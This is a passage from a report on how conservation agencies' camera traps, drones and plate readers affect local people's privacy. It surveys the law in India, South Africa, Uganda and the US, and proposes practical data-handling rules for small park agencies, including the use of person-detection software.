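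A woman who wanted to enforce the security duty would have to complain to the forest department first. If that failed, she could go to the Data Protection Board, which has four members for the whole country. The Board can impose fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees, but the money goes to the government, and the Act gives her no compensation. She also risks a fine of up to 10,000 rupees, a large sum for a household that depends on firewood and grass, if the Board decides her complaint was false or frivolous.

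The worst incident at Corbett, in which men shared a picture of an autistic woman, was probably already a crime when it happened in 2017. Section 354C of the Indian Penal Code made it an offence for a man to share a picture of a woman in a private act where she would expect nobody to be watching, and the current code keeps the offence. It isn't clear whether anyone reported the men, and a stronger privacy law would do little for a family that is afraid to go to the police.

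The constitution offers another basis for challenging this surveillance. In the Puttaswamy case of 2017, the Supreme Court recognised a right to privacy and held that the State may limit it only under a law, for a legitimate aim and in proportion to that aim. Simlai told Mongabay India that secretly photographing people with camera traps potentially violates Articles 14, 19 and 21 of the constitution, which protect equality, freedoms such as speech and movement, and life and personal liberty. The forest department could easily show a legitimate aim, but it might struggle to name a law that lets it photograph women collecting grass, or to explain why it needs to keep the pictures.

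Indian courts often let a charity or activist sue on behalf of people who can't, so the women wouldn't have to bring such a case themselves. Simlai's research has reportedly contributed to a case before the Supreme Court, but there is no sign of a ruling on the cameras.

### A right to be in the forest

The Forest Rights Act 2006 affects how a picture taken in a forest can be used as evidence, though it doesn't mention cameras. Under section 3, communities can claim the right to graze animals and to collect forest produce they have traditionally gathered, including brushwood, honey and herbs. If the authorities have recognised a woman's right to collect brushwood in a certain forest, a picture of her doing so is not evidence of an offence, and she can cite that right if officials ask what she was doing there.

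Many people don't have recognized rights under India's Forest Rights Act. A village assembly receives claims, and committees dominated by officials then decide them. Communities that aren't on the official list of Scheduled Tribes must show that they have lived in the forest and depended on it for three generations, defined as 75 years. This is difficult to prove for herders who move with the seasons and for families whose villages the forest department calls encroachments. Section 4 forbids evicting people from forest land they occupy until officials finish checking their claims, but it doesn't forbid monitoring them in the meantime.

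People have won important cases under this law. In 2013, the Supreme Court asked village assemblies in the Niyamgiri hills of Odisha, the state where Similipal lies, to consider whether a planned bauxite mine would violate their rights. All 12 assemblies rejected the mine, and the central government then refused to approve it.

The Niyamgiri case was about land and worship, not privacy. No section of the Forest Rights Act clearly requires an assembly's consent before a department puts up a camera. But section 5 gives assemblies a role in protecting forests and wildlife and in regulating access to community forests. An assembly could reasonably argue that it can't do this without knowing where the cameras are and what they record.

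### South Africa's exceptions have conditions

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act 2013 is fully in force and binds public bodies, so in principle it covers SANParks. A number plate logged with a time and place is personal information if someone can connect it to a driver. Under the Act's purpose limitation rule, a body may not use data collected for one stated purpose for another without fresh authority. But a body may reuse data when necessary to prevent or investigate offences, so a park could lawfully pass some plate records to the police.

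The widest exception is in section 6. The Act does not apply at all when a public body uses personal information for national security, defence or public safety, or to prevent, investigate or prosecute offences. However, the exception applies only "to the extent that adequate safeguards have been established in legislation". If SANParks relies on this section for the plate log, it should be able to name the legislation and the safeguards, and a confidential internal policy would not be enough.

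Nerushka Bowan, a technology lawyer, told Ngwenya that Section 37 allows exemptions for "security" or "research" and could let conservation surveillance avoid full compliance. That risk is real, but an agency can't exempt itself. The Information Regulator, which enforces the Act, must decide that the public interest substantially outweighs the harm to privacy and publish a notice in the government gazette. It may also attach conditions. An exemption for Kruger's cameras would therefore be on the public record, and residents could challenge it.

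Anyone can complain to the Information Regulator, and a person whose data a public body has misused can sue for damages without proving intent or negligence. Bowan said liability falls on the authority that processes the data rather than on the company that sold the equipment or the donor that paid for it. A resident near Kruger would therefore know whom to sue if she could find out which authority had her data.

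In 2023, South Africa's Information Regulator issued a formal order against the police after officers used WhatsApp to share the personal details of women who had been raped near Krugersdorp. The leak at Corbett was similar, but the department there faced no regulator.

South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down parts of the country's phone-tapping law in 2021, partly because the law didn't require officials to tell people afterwards that their calls had been tapped. The journalist Sam Sole and the newsroom amaBhungane brought the case. Sole could prove he had been tapped because part of a transcript had surfaced in other court proceedings, but a driver whose plate someone has looked up at Kruger is unlikely to have similar proof.

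### Four requests for records

South Africa's Promotion of Access to Information Act 2000 gives people a right to ask public bodies for records. The reporters on Ngwenya's investigation used it to test whether an outsider could find out "who controls the surveillance data, and who has access to it". They sent requests to SANParks, the national environment department, the police and the North West Parks Board, which runs reserves in another province. They asked for records on surveillance technology, data-sharing agreements and purchasing.

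No records had been released by the time of publication. The environment department and the SANParks chief executive's office acknowledged the request. Staff at the North West board passed it around from 21 October 2025 to 28 January 2026 without giving a substantive answer. Ngwenya reports no reply from the police.

A public body normally has 30 days to answer and may extend this once by up to 30 more. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the request as refused, and the requester can challenge the refusal. The North West board took 99 days, longer than even the extended limit. Four requests from one team can't show how these bodies treat requests in general, and some of the delay may have come from poor administration rather than secrecy. But a villager with no editor or lawyer would probably do no better than this team did.

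SANParks used the phrase "highly confidential" when answering separate press questions about its policy on using donor money for surveillance technology such as plate cameras and drones. The environment department told the reporters that "state security protocols and applicable legislation" guided SANParks in these matters, and that neither the department nor SANParks had donor-funded surveillance projects in national parks.

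Some secrecy is justified. The information law allows a body to withhold records that would reveal its investigative methods or endanger someone, and camera locations could help poachers. But SANParks had already published a tender that listed eleven camera sites and described the equipment at each. Knowing which officials can search the plate log, and how long the records are kept, would be much less useful to a poacher. The law also requires a body to give reasons for any refusal and to release the parts of a record that it has no grounds to withhold, so SANParks could have blacked out operational details in a data-sharing agreement and released the rest.

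### Uganda's law lets the agency judge for itself

Uganda's Data Protection and Privacy Act 2019 also applies to public bodies, including the Uganda Wildlife Authority. It normally requires consent, but a public body does not need consent where the data are necessary for a public duty, for national security or for preventing and prosecuting offences. Most of what the authority does with EarthRanger could fit at least one of these exceptions.

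Unlike a South African agency under section 37, the authority doesn't need to ask a regulator before relying on these exemptions. The Act bars bodies from keeping data longer than necessary, except for law enforcement or national security. A villager whom rangers once suspected could stay in the records for years without any official having to review the entry.

Someone who believes that an agency has broken the law can complain to the Personal Data Protection Office, which is part of the government's information technology authority. A person who suffers damage or distress can also ask a court for compensation. In 2025, the office upheld a complaint by several Ugandans that Google had failed to register with it. The ruling shows that the office can act against a powerful organisation, but gives little indication of whether it would take on an agency that works with the army. The office seems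 to have made no comparable decision against the wildlife authority.

The Act could still help someone like Charles Oyaka, who said rangers arrested him on his family's land near Murchison Falls. It gives people a right to ask what data a body has about them. Oyaka could ask for the record of his arrest, which might include the coordinates. The authority might refuse, or release the record without the rangers' movements because those are data about other people. If it refused in writing, he could show the refusal to a court.

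For the beatings he described, the right law is the Human Rights (Enforcement) Act 2019 rather than data protection law. The Act allows Ugandan courts to hold officials personally liable for violating someone's rights. Using either law takes time and usually requires a lawyer.

### When software picks the suspect

Section 71 of South Africa's privacy act restricts decisions that software makes about people. Bowan told Ngwenya that it requires explanations for automated outcomes. This could matter to a driver flagged by a plate reader, but the section covers a decision only if it is based solely on automated processing that profiles a person's location, conduct or other traits, and only if it has legal consequences for that person or affects them substantially.

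Suppose software flags a car because it often drives past rhino areas at night. If a barrier automatically refuses the car entry, section 71 of the South African act probably applies. If a ranger reads the alert and decides to stop the car, the agency can argue that a human made the decision, even if the ranger stops every car the software flags. Uganda's law has a similar right with the same weakness, and India's has none. Bowan also pointed out that the South African act doesn't directly cover bias, misidentification or false accusations.

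The European Union has more specific rules. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. A tool such as PAWS, which scores places rather than people, would normally fall outside the ban. The Act classes some other police software as "high-risk", including some tools for profiling suspects and for judging how reliable evidence is. Makers and users of this software will have duties such as managing risks, keeping records and providing human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date for this group of tools as 2 December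 2027. The rules could apply to rangers in an EU country who have the power to investigate crimes, but they wouldn't normally apply to a park agency in Africa or India.

### Hidden cameras on American land

Wildlife officers in the United States have put hidden cameras on private land without a warrant, and federal courts have mostly allowed it. This has happened even though U.S. wildlife agencies have far more money than Uganda's and U.S. courts regularly strike down laws.

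The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches. In *Hester v. United States* (1924), the Supreme Court held that this protection doesn't extend to open fields. This rule, known as the open-fields doctrine, in practice covers any land beyond the immediate surroundings of a home, including dense woods. Suderman (2026), writing for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents landowners free of charge, estimates that it covers about 96 per cent of private land in the country.

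The Supreme Court confirmed the open fields doctrine in *Oliver v. United States* (1984). It reasoned that open fields are not where people carry on the "intimate activities" the Fourth Amendment is meant to shelter, and that fences and signs don't usually stop the public from seeing rural land.

In 2009, a federal appeals court applied the open fields doctrine to a wildlife camera. Officers from Virginia's game department had hidden the camera in a farmer's field without a warrant, and it filmed him killing two protected hawks. The court upheld his conviction. The officers had good reason to suspect a crime, but the doctrine would have allowed the camera even if they had suspected nothing.

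In the best-known challenge, Terry Rainwaters and Hunter Hollingsworth sued the Tennessee Wildlife Resources Agency after finding hidden cameras on their property, according to the Institute for Justice (2024), which represented them. Judge Jeffrey Usman (2024) wrote for the state's Court of Appeals in *Terry Rainwaters et al. v. Tennessee Wildlife Resources Agency et al* that the cameras belonged to the US Fish and Wildlife Service. But a state officer, Kevin Hoofman, had fixed one to a tree on Hollingsworth's land in November 2017, cutting a branch to do so.

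The two sides disagreed about whether the state shared responsibility for the cameras, and on appeal they limited the case to four other visits. On each visit, Hoofman entered without a warrant and took photographs. The court therefore didn't decide whether the agency could leave a camera on the land. But if officers need a warrant to walk onto the land, they presumably need one to install a camera there.

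The agency had no written policy on when officers could enter private land and no limit on how long they could stay. It didn't tell owners about visits or record all of them, and it couldn't say how many times its officers had entered these two properties. It argued that the searches were reasonable because officers went only where they believed someone was hunting. Usman compared the officers' power to that of British customs officers in colonial Boston, who could search wherever they themselves suspected smuggling.

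The men won because Tennessee's constitution protects "possessions", while the federal one protects "effects". Tennessee courts have long read "possessions" to include land that people actually occupy or use. The men's land had gates and "No Trespassing" signs, and they farmed, fished, camped or hunted on it, so the court held that the agency had violated their rights.

The victory had limits. A lower court had declared the state's entry law invalid everywhere, but the appeals court reversed that ruling because officers may still enter wild land that nobody occupies. The men received one dollar in damages. The lower court had also refused to order the agency to stop, and the men did not appeal that refusal.

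### What has changed since Rainwaters

The Tennessee ruling stands because the state chose not to appeal. By the Institute for Justice's count, six other states had also rejected the open-fields doctrine by then. But these rulings rest on state constitutions, and the federal doctrine remains in force. A federal wildlife officer in Tennessee can still rely on it, even though federal cameras led the two men to sue.

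Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected the doctrine on 21 July 2026. The majority opinion in *Punxsutawney Hunting Club, Inc. v. Pennsylvania Game Commission* (Brobson, 2026) describes how warden Mark Gritzer left a trail camera on a hunting club's land for 78 days. He suspected someone of illegally feeding elk and hoped the camera would provide grounds for charges. Gritzer and other officers had entered the land of two neighbouring clubs at least 15 to 22 times since 2013 without consent, a warrant or probable cause.

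The court struck down two provisions that let officers enter private land even if the owner had posted signs. Officers now need a warrant, or one of the usual exceptions, if the owner has taken "sufficient steps" to keep people out. They may still search land with no signs or fences and act on what they can see from outside. The commission told Deer & Deer Hunting that it was disappointed but would keep enforcing wildlife laws within the new limits. In October, the state's governor signed a law limiting searches by game wardens, according to Outdoor News' *Gov. Shapiro signs law limiting searches by Pennsylvania game wardens* (2026).

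Other states have taken the opposite approach. On 20 November 2026, an Alabama appeals court ruled against landowners who had challenged a similar entry law. They plan to take the case to the state's supreme court (Institute for Justice's *Shoals Area Landowners Will Ask Alabama Supreme Court to Hear Case* (2026)).

Strong courts can stop the practice, but only slowly and one state at a time. The Pennsylvania clubs sued in 2021 and waited about five years for a ruling. Pennsylvania's highest court had approved the same kind of search in 2007, so for nearly two decades landowners there had little chance of winning. The Tennessee agency could have written an entry policy and kept a log of visits at little cost, but nobody required it to.

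### Who can put up a "No Trespassing" sign?

Members of the Pennsylvania clubs told the court they valued their land as a place to talk about family matters, marital problems and romantic feelings, which they wouldn't discuss where strangers might overhear. Women around Corbett gave Simlai much the same reasons for going to the forest.

The Tennessee men reacted to surveillance much as those women did. Rainwaters felt "exposed" and hesitated to invite guests. Hollingsworth camped and fished on his land less often, partly because he feared that officers were watching him and his girlfriend. At the hearing, the agency suggested that the men should stop hunting on their land if they wanted officers to stay away.

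The main legal difference is that the Americans could keep other people out. In Pennsylvania, the clubs' gates, signs and purple boundary paint helped prove that they expected privacy. A woman gathering grass in a state-owned forest can't lock a gate or plant evergreens to block the view, because she shares the forest with her neighbours and the agency that watches her also controls the land.

People don't always need to own land formally to challenge a camera on it. Rainwaters leased the land from his brother, and the Tennessee court considered how he used it rather than who owned it. That reasoning could help a family that has farmed or grazed the same land for generations without a title. But nobody disputed that Rainwaters was entitled to be there. A Van Gujjar herder or a resident of a village classed as an encroachment would probably have to prove a right to be there before a court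 would consider the camera.

Going to court can also expose people without secure rights to new risks. To sue over a picture taken in a forest, a villager has to admit being there, which the forest department may treat as an offence. Rainwaters and Hollingsworth had free lawyers and could describe visits to their own land without that risk. WPSU's *State Supreme Court rules warrantless searches by Pa. game officials are unconstitutional* (2026) quotes Frank Stockdale, president of the Punxsutawney club, calling the Pennsylvania ruling "a victory for all landowners". The ruling gives no new protection to people who hunt or gather on public land.

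## What rules on pictures and data could a small agency keep?

An agency can limit what its staff do with pictures of people without waiting for a court to require it. It could borrow from three sets of guidance that researchers have published. They mostly agree, except about apparent crimes, but none comes with evidence that following it protects the people in the pictures.

The broadest set of rules, *Principles for the socially responsible use of conservation monitoring technology and data* (Sandbrook, Clark and colleagues, 2021), covers cameras, drones, sound recorders and social media posts. Under these principles, users should first acknowledge that their equipment can affect people. They should also assess beforehand whom it might harm, and use it only where it passes a proportionality test. The other principles concern consent, openness, vulnerable groups and data protection.

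*Conservation and people* (Sharma, Fiechter and colleagues, 2020) sets out a narrower code for camera-trap research, drawing on the Snow Leopard Trust's work in Asia. The code requires researchers to get written permission from whoever has authority over the land, and to tell residents beforehand what the cameras are for and what will happen to pictures of people. Researchers should also invite residents to take part in the work.

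The University of Bristol's *Responsible drone use in biodiversity conservation* summarises an international team's guidelines for drone pilots. Pilots should consult residents before a flight, avoid filming recognisable people unless that is the aim, and handle any footage of people carefully. According to Forests News' *How to use drones with respect for people and wildlife* (2023), they should also mark the drone, wear something like a high-visibility jacket and check with residents before sharing footage.

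Corbett's drone team did nearly the opposite in villages of marginalised communities. Mongabay India reported that the team turned up unannounced and sometimes spread misinformation, such as claims that the drones could recognise faces and were linked to people's identity cards. Some staff told Simlai that the aim was to create an "atmosphere of terror", which suggests the frightening flights there were not accidents.

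### Should researchers report a crime?

Suppose a research camera photographs a man with a rifle and a dead deer. Sharma and colleagues think researchers have a duty to report a serious crime, even if doing so invades someone's privacy. They also think residents should be told in advance that this could happen, and that researchers should consider whether the accused is likely to be treated fairly. Their code doesn't define "serious", so researchers might disagree about whether to report someone for collecting firewood.

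Sandbrook and colleagues are stricter. They say researchers and charities shouldn't routinely give governments data about people unless they have a prior agreement, receive a warrant or see an imminent threat to human life. Ideally, the agreement would bar law-enforcement agencies from using the data. The dead deer meets none of these conditions, so the researcher would have to wait for a warrant. But the police are unlikely to seek a warrant for a picture they don't know exists, so this rule would shield many poachers along with the villagers. That may be acceptable where rangers beat suspects, but it is harder to justify where poachers are wiping out a species.

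Neither answer fits a park agency well, because both assume that the researcher and the authorities are separate. If an agency's own rangers make arrests, the authorities have the picture as soon as somebody collects the memory card. The agency would have to make that separation internally, between the staff who count animals and the staff who enforce the law.

Sandbrook and colleagues write that their principles "require testing". Before publishing them, they asked for comments on Twitter and an online forum for conservation technology, where they probably heard more from people who run the equipment than from people it photographs. Mongabay India reported that the conservation journal Oryx has since added both the principles and the camera-trap code to its ethical standards. This gives researchers a reason to follow them, but gives none to a ranger who never publishes papers.

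Sharma and colleagues say that, in their experience, talking openly with residents has helped them lose fewer cameras, but the 2017 survey of camera-trap researchers could not confirm this. A proper test of the rules would also have to record complaints and ask women whether they feel freer in the forest.

### Before anyone switches on a camera

A small agency can agree on a purpose for its pictures and data in one meeting and write it on one sheet of paper. Sharma and colleagues allow a broad purpose, so that researchers can use the pictures for questions that come up later, but they want researchers to state at the start whether law enforcement is one of the aims. Sandbrook and colleagues warn against using data about people for any purpose those people have not discussed and agreed to.

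A park agency should state the purpose of its cameras narrowly. "Conservation and management" would cover both counting tigers and fining a woman for collecting firewood. A better statement would also rule some uses out: "We use these cameras to count tigers. We will not use them to enforce rules on firewood, grass or grazing." The main risk is that managers later change how they use the cameras without updating the statement.

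Keeping cameras away from paths, washing places and places people use as toilets takes some staff time and means fewer tiger pictures. The agency also has to ask the right people where these places are. Sandbrook and colleagues point out that few women attend most village consultations on conservation, so an agency that asks only at a village meeting may learn where men walk but not where women do. A female member of staff or a local women's group could ask the women separately.

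The hard case is a stream bed that both tigers and women use, as at Corbett. Many camera traps have a timer, so staff could run that camera only at night, though they would miss tigers by day. A well-placed camera can also start photographing people later, when residents change their routes with the seasons or a guard moves it without telling anyone.

Signs are cheap and take little skill to make, though they need a good translation and a drawing for people who can't read. Sandbrook and colleagues recommend putting them at the entrances to an area and in public places nearby. The signs needn't give the location of every camera. But Sandbrook and colleagues also call for a name and a phone number or email address on each device, which is awkward for an agency that hides its cameras from poachers and thieves.

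Dertien and colleagues defended secrecy where poaching is the main threat. Charudutt Mishra of the Snow Leopard Trust told The Hindu that it was "unwise and unethical to use a stealth mode". A sign at the forest entrance partly addresses both concerns, because residents learn that there are cameras but poachers don't learn where they are. But if the sign says the cameras are for wildlife research and rangers then use the pictures to issue fines, residents will have good reason to distrust the next sign.

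### Half a million pictures

Software can pick out most pictures of people before staff look at them, but it misses some, and staff still have to check the ones it flags. Suppose a park's cameras take 500,000 pictures a year and 4 per cent of them, or 20,000, show people. A detector that catches 97 per cent of these will find 19,400 and miss 600. If it also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 480,000 pictures, it will add 9,600 false alarms. Staff then have 29,000 pictures to check, which takes about 40 hours at five seconds each.

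The 600 missed pictures are harder to deal with because they stay among 471,000 that everyone assumes show only animals or empty forest. Checking them all by eye at the same speed would take about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, so in practice nobody will do it. Anyone who later shares the wildlife pictures may also share some that show people.

The software need not be expensive. On eight processor threads, roughly equivalent to a laptop, Fergus processed 19 pictures a minute with a program that also names the species. At that rate, a year's pictures would take about 18 days, running continuously. A powerful graphics card would cut this to about 15 hours. Staff don't need to write code, either. In *DeepForestVisionV2*, Magaldi, d'Audiffret and colleagues (2026) describe an open tool for African forests that sorts photographs and videos offline through an ordinary program window. They tested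 it in Uganda, and one of them works for the Uganda Wildlife Authority.

### How good are the detectors?

Figures on how well current detectors recognise people are surprisingly hard to find. Microsoft's *Model Zoo and Release Schedules* gives the share of animals found as the main measure for the latest MegaDetector. Magaldi and colleagues left pictures of people out of their scores because MegaDetector assigns that label, and Fergus's accuracy tests covered only animals. Measuring animals makes sense for biologists, but the most important figure for privacy is how reliably a detector recognises people.

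An older result suggests that the invented detector is realistic. Fennell (2022), in *Use of object detection in camera trap image identification*, reported that MegaDetector found 95 per cent of the pictures of people in a study of outdoor recreation in British Columbia. At that rate, the invented park would miss 1,000 pictures of people a year instead of 600. Of the pictures MegaDetector labelled as human, 99 per cent did show people, compared with 67 per cent in the invented park. But false alarms make up a smaller share of these labels where people are common, as they presumably were on those trails.

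*Habitat sharing and interspecies interactions in caves used by bats*, a study in the Republic of Congo, gives the nearest recent figure for false alarms. MegaDetector wrongly reported an animal or a person in 2.3 per cent of the photographs.

*Essential tools but overlooked bias* (Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI programs with online volunteers on pictures from 35 cameras in Spain's Doñana National Park. The volunteers' "human" labels, which also covered vehicles, were correct more often than those of DeepFaune, one of the programs. The other program's "human" labels were also correct less often than the volunteers', but that difference was borderline.

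The most careful recent test of masking people in video was done on dairy farms rather than in forests. *OpenVeil* (Yang and Hostens, 2026) used one program to flag anything that might be a person and a second to reject the mistakes. On 731 frames of barn video, the two programs together covered all 172 people and put a false mask on an estimated 3.3 per cent of frames. The best of the other detectors, held to the same level of false masks, covered 126 of them.

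An agency shouldn't expect to do as well in a forest. Yang and Hostens acknowledge that one of them drew the boxes around people in the test frames while checking the software's suggestions, so the count would omit anyone whom both the software and the reviewer missed. Even without that problem, a perfect score on 172 people is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 1.7 per cent.

The test also shows why an agency shouldn't rely on blurring faces. A face detector found a face for only 66 of the 172 people, because the cameras often photographed workers from above or behind, or showed only a pair of boots behind a wall. People can also recognise a neighbour by her clothes or the way she carries a bundle of wood. If an agency wants to keep a picture, it should mask the whole body.

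The biggest gap in the testing is at night, when park staff most want to know who is in the forest. None of the night frames in the barn test showed a person, and Santoro and colleagues had too few night pictures of people to give a score.

Microsoft advises users to "test on your own images before trusting any number". A small agency could do this cheaply by having staff walk past its cameras a hundred times, by day and by night, sometimes crouching or carrying wood. A hundred passes would give only a rough estimate of how often the detector misses people, but they would quickly show if it fails on people bent under a load.

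### Look first, or delete unseen?

To check the flagged pictures, a staff member has to look at 19,400 pictures of people, many of them neighbours. Deleting the pictures unseen avoids that but destroys evidence. Suppose 40 of the 20,000 pictures of people show someone with a gun or a snare. Deleting everything the detector flags would destroy about 39 of them, along with 9,600 pictures without people, some of which may show a tiger. It could also destroy evidence that would help a villager, such as a picture of a ranger beating someone.

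In *Multi‐Species Impacts of Invasive Opuntia Cacti on Mammal Habitat Use*, a study in Kenya, researchers checked every picture that MegaDetector gave at least a 10 per cent chance of showing a person or vehicle. They discarded any that did show one before putting the rest online for volunteers to identify the animals. A few researchers therefore saw the passers-by, but the volunteers did not see most of them. At Doñana, by contrast, a picture of a person stayed on the volunteer website until at least two volunteers had labelled it.

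A park could have staff check the flagged pictures from its closed core but lock away those from its buffer zone, where most people have a lawful reason to be. Suppose the core cameras take 200,000 of the 500,000 pictures, and 1,000 of those show people. Staff would have about 5,000 flagged pictures to check, which would take seven hours instead of the 40 needed for both zones. The software would move the other 24,000 or so to a locked folder and delete them after a month. Nobody would open the folder without a specific reason, such as a reported assault or a carcass near one of the cameras.

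This arrangement still loses some evidence, because no one will know to ask about a poacher who leaves no trace. It would also be unfair at a place like Similipal, where two villages remain inside the core. Cameras near those villages should follow the buffer-zone rule.

Voices need similar treatment, but the three sets of guidance contain little advice on removing them. The simplest method is to keep less sound. An agency that uses recorders to detect gunshots could save a few seconds around each suspected shot and delete everything else. Software can also detect and remove speech, though it will probably miss distant or quiet voices. Staff could test the software by talking at measured distances from a recorder in the forest.

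### Who can open the folder?

Limiting access to the pictures costs almost nothing, but it is quite inconvenient. The leak at Corbett began with memory cards that junior workers could open. A small agency could have staff seal each card in a numbered envelope at the camera and let only two named people copy it. Someone could still look at a card in the forest, but a broken seal would show that this might have happened. Ideally, the two people would not come from the same villages as the people in the pictures.

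Cameras that transmit their pictures need a different rule, because everyone who receives an alert can keep or forward it. Fergus plans an option for short text alerts that leave the picture at the site. Until that is available, an agency can remove "person" from the alert triggers for buffer-zone cameras.

If cameras send pictures through a commercial email account, the email company handles every one, even when the agency owns the computer that analyses them. Fergus describes a fully local set-up that avoids this, but someone has to maintain a server, a secure network connection, backups and a reliable power supply. An agency with one data officer may therefore be safer storing pictures on memory cards.

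If each user has a separate password, the computer can automatically log who opened what. Otherwise, staff can write their name, the date, the camera and the reason in a notebook beside the computer. Logs usually fail because staff share a password or because nobody reads them. A log also can't show that someone photographed the screen with a phone. Logs work best when they are short, and if the buffer-zone folder normally stays closed, there should be only a few entries a month to check.

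### Deleting pictures and answering the police

Sandbrook and colleagues recommend deleting data as soon as nobody needs them, but don't suggest a number of days. Sharma and colleagues set no time limit. If the agency deleted pictures thirty days after staff copied the memory card, rangers would have some time to find a carcass and ask for the pictures taken nearby. The agency could keep a simple count, such as "seven people, camera 12, 3 May", for as long as it likes.

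Setting up automatic deletion takes basic computer skills, but finding every copy takes more skill because some may be in backups and inboxes. *Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* also warns that data is difficult to remove from a trained model. An agency should not give a developer pictures of people to train software with, because it could not reliably have them removed later.

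The agency will have to keep some pictures longer as evidence. This exception could make the rule meaningless if staff mark every doubtful picture "under investigation", so each picture held as evidence should have a case number and a date when someone must decide whether to keep it.

To handle police requests, the agency needs a one-page form and perhaps a day of a lawyer's time. The form should ask for the police officer's name, the suspected offence, the legal basis for the request, and the camera and hours concerned. The data officer would hand over only the pictures from that camera and those hours, and would refuse a request for "everyone who passed in March" unless a court ordered it.

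The agency should apply the same form to its own rangers. It should also publish a short list of offences that staff will report without being asked, such as carrying a firearm in the closed core, killing a protected animal or attacking a person. Gathering firewood and grazing cattle would not be on it. This approach follows Sharma and colleagues on reporting serious crimes, and Sandbrook and colleagues on keeping the police from browsing the agency's pictures and data. Residents would also know the consequences in advance, whereas the man photographed with a gun in Kyrgyzstan may not have known them.

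The form is no use if police or soldiers already sit in the control room and watch the same screen. The agency would then have to keep pictures of people off the shared platform. Sandbrook and colleagues warn that data-sharing agreements with governments often end up giving the state all the data, so a bad agreement can be worse than none.

### Six rules for one data officer

An agency with a single data officer can't run every control well. It could start with these six:

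1. Publish one page that states what the cameras are for, which uses the agency rules out and which offences it will report. Put a short version on a sign at every entrance, with a phone number.
2. Ask residents, including women separately, before choosing camera sites. Put no camera where people wash or relieve themselves.
3. Let only the data officer and one named deputy copy or open unsorted pictures. Give other staff the wildlife pictures after the software has removed those it flags as showing people.
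4. Check flagged pictures from the closed core, and leave those from the buffer zone and around villages unopened.
5. Delete all flagged pictures of people after 30 days, except those with a case number.
6. Open or hand over a picture of a person from the locked folder only in response to a written request that names the offence, the camera and the time. Keep the requests in a file, which also serves as the log.

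With the invented figures, checking the core pictures would take the officer less than an hour a month. Copying cards, running the software and answering requests would take longer. If the officer has no time even for the checking, the agency should delete the flagged pictures unseen rather than let them pile up, because a backlog of 29,000 unguarded pictures makes another leak likely.

The officer will usually be junior to the people most likely to want an exception. A park director could still order the officer to open the folder, but the sixth rule would require that order to be in writing.

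## Who outside a park agency can check it?

A written record of a park director's order to open a locked folder is useful only if someone outside the agency can read it and object. Courts and regulators can, but they are slow. Donors, residents, equipment makers and the organisations that run parks for governments might act sooner.

Most of the evidence on how well they do this comes from allegations of violence by rangers rather than misuse of cameras. It is still relevant, because a donor that doesn't hear about a beating is unlikely to hear about a leaked photograph.

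### Conditions on money and equipment

A donor that pays for drones can require the agency to fly them only inside the park and not to share the footage with the army. If the agency breaks these conditions, the donor can stop paying. But it can't discipline a ranger, and it would struggle to take back cameras already on trees. It also relies on somebody to report breaches, and on the country's police and courts to deal with any crime.

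The conservation charity WWF ran into this problem at Salonga National Park in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2019, after BuzzFeed News reported alleged murders, rapes and beatings by rangers whom WWF supported in several countries, the charity appointed an independent panel to examine its own role. *Embedding Human Rights in Nature Conservation* (Pillay, Knox and MacKinnon, 2020) sets out the panel's findings. At Salonga, WWF appointed the park director and paid for much of the rangers' support, but a state agency gave the rangers their orders. WWF's field staff reported allegations of abuse in December 2016. Three months later, managers decided to investigate, but they never did, apparently because they expected the state agency to resist.

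Two investigations in 2019 gathered widespread allegations of murder, rape and torture by rangers and soldiers. By July 2020, WWF had referred some cases to the military authorities, but nobody had been prosecuted, and the state agency had not approved a code of conduct for the rangers. WWF had little basis for holding its partners accountable, because none of its agreements with state agencies in the period under review mentioned their human rights responsibilities.

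WWF had supplied rangers in Nepal, through the government, with cameras and a real-time monitoring system. In July 2020, a youth from the Chepang, an Indigenous people, died after a beating, and Chepang families lost their homes in a forced removal. WWF suspended its funding for ranger training and field equipment at Chitwan National Park until investigations into both events had finished. Rangers presumably kept using the cameras they already had.

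In Rainforest Foundation UK's *Excusing conservation wrongs* (2020), a joint statement, campaign groups complained that the panel had found WWF culpable without assigning blame. WWF had written the panel's terms of reference, which did not include deciding whether particular rangers had committed the alleged abuses.

### What American vetting catches

The United States sets conditions by law as well as by contract. The Leahy Laws bar the government from using certain funds to help a foreign security unit if credible evidence links the unit to torture or another gross violation of human rights. The State Department generally treats rangers as a security force, so it vets ranger units before they receive this aid. Each approval lasts a year.

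*Combating Wildlife Trafficking* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, describes the gaps in vetting. The State Department doesn't vet soldiers who patrol alongside rangers unless the soldiers also receive American money. The vetting law also doesn't cover money that Congress gives directly to the US Fish and Wildlife Service for similar work abroad. From 2013 to 2018, the service put $117 million into projects that included support for rangers, and only about half of it came from USAID, the US aid agency. Much of the rest may have needed no vetting.

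The standard is also too high to cover most of what happened around Corbett. Flying a drone at women with firewood or sharing a photograph to shame someone would probably not count as a gross violation, so the rangers could pass the vetting and receive more drones.

American officials learned of many of the allegations from the press. State Department staff told GAO they were surprised by the BuzzFeed articles because they had expected embassies and charities to report such allegations to them. GAO did not check whether the allegations were true.

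The Fish and Wildlife Service eventually responded forcefully, freezing all new awards from its international programme in September 2019. According to the House Natural Resources Committee (2021), the Service's parent department withheld $12.3 million and ruled a year later that no further funding could go out until controls improved. A freeze like this gets the attention of every charity that wants the money, but it also stops projects that nobody has complained about.

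Follow-up was weaker. GAO's *Wildlife Trafficking* (2024) examined 19 awards, which were not chosen to be representative. Several of USAID's partners submitted their plans for protecting residents' rights 6 to 21 months late. One organisation in Tanzania did not intend to start such work until the fourth year of its award.

GAO made nine recommendations, and all three agencies involved agreed with them. By March 2026, GAO had closed one, after the State Department began requiring partners in new agreements to report allegations of abuse "in a timely manner". That wording sets no specific deadline, whereas USAID generally required a report within 72 hours. Two of the eight open recommendations are for USAID, most of which no longer exists.

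### The World Bank at Ruaha

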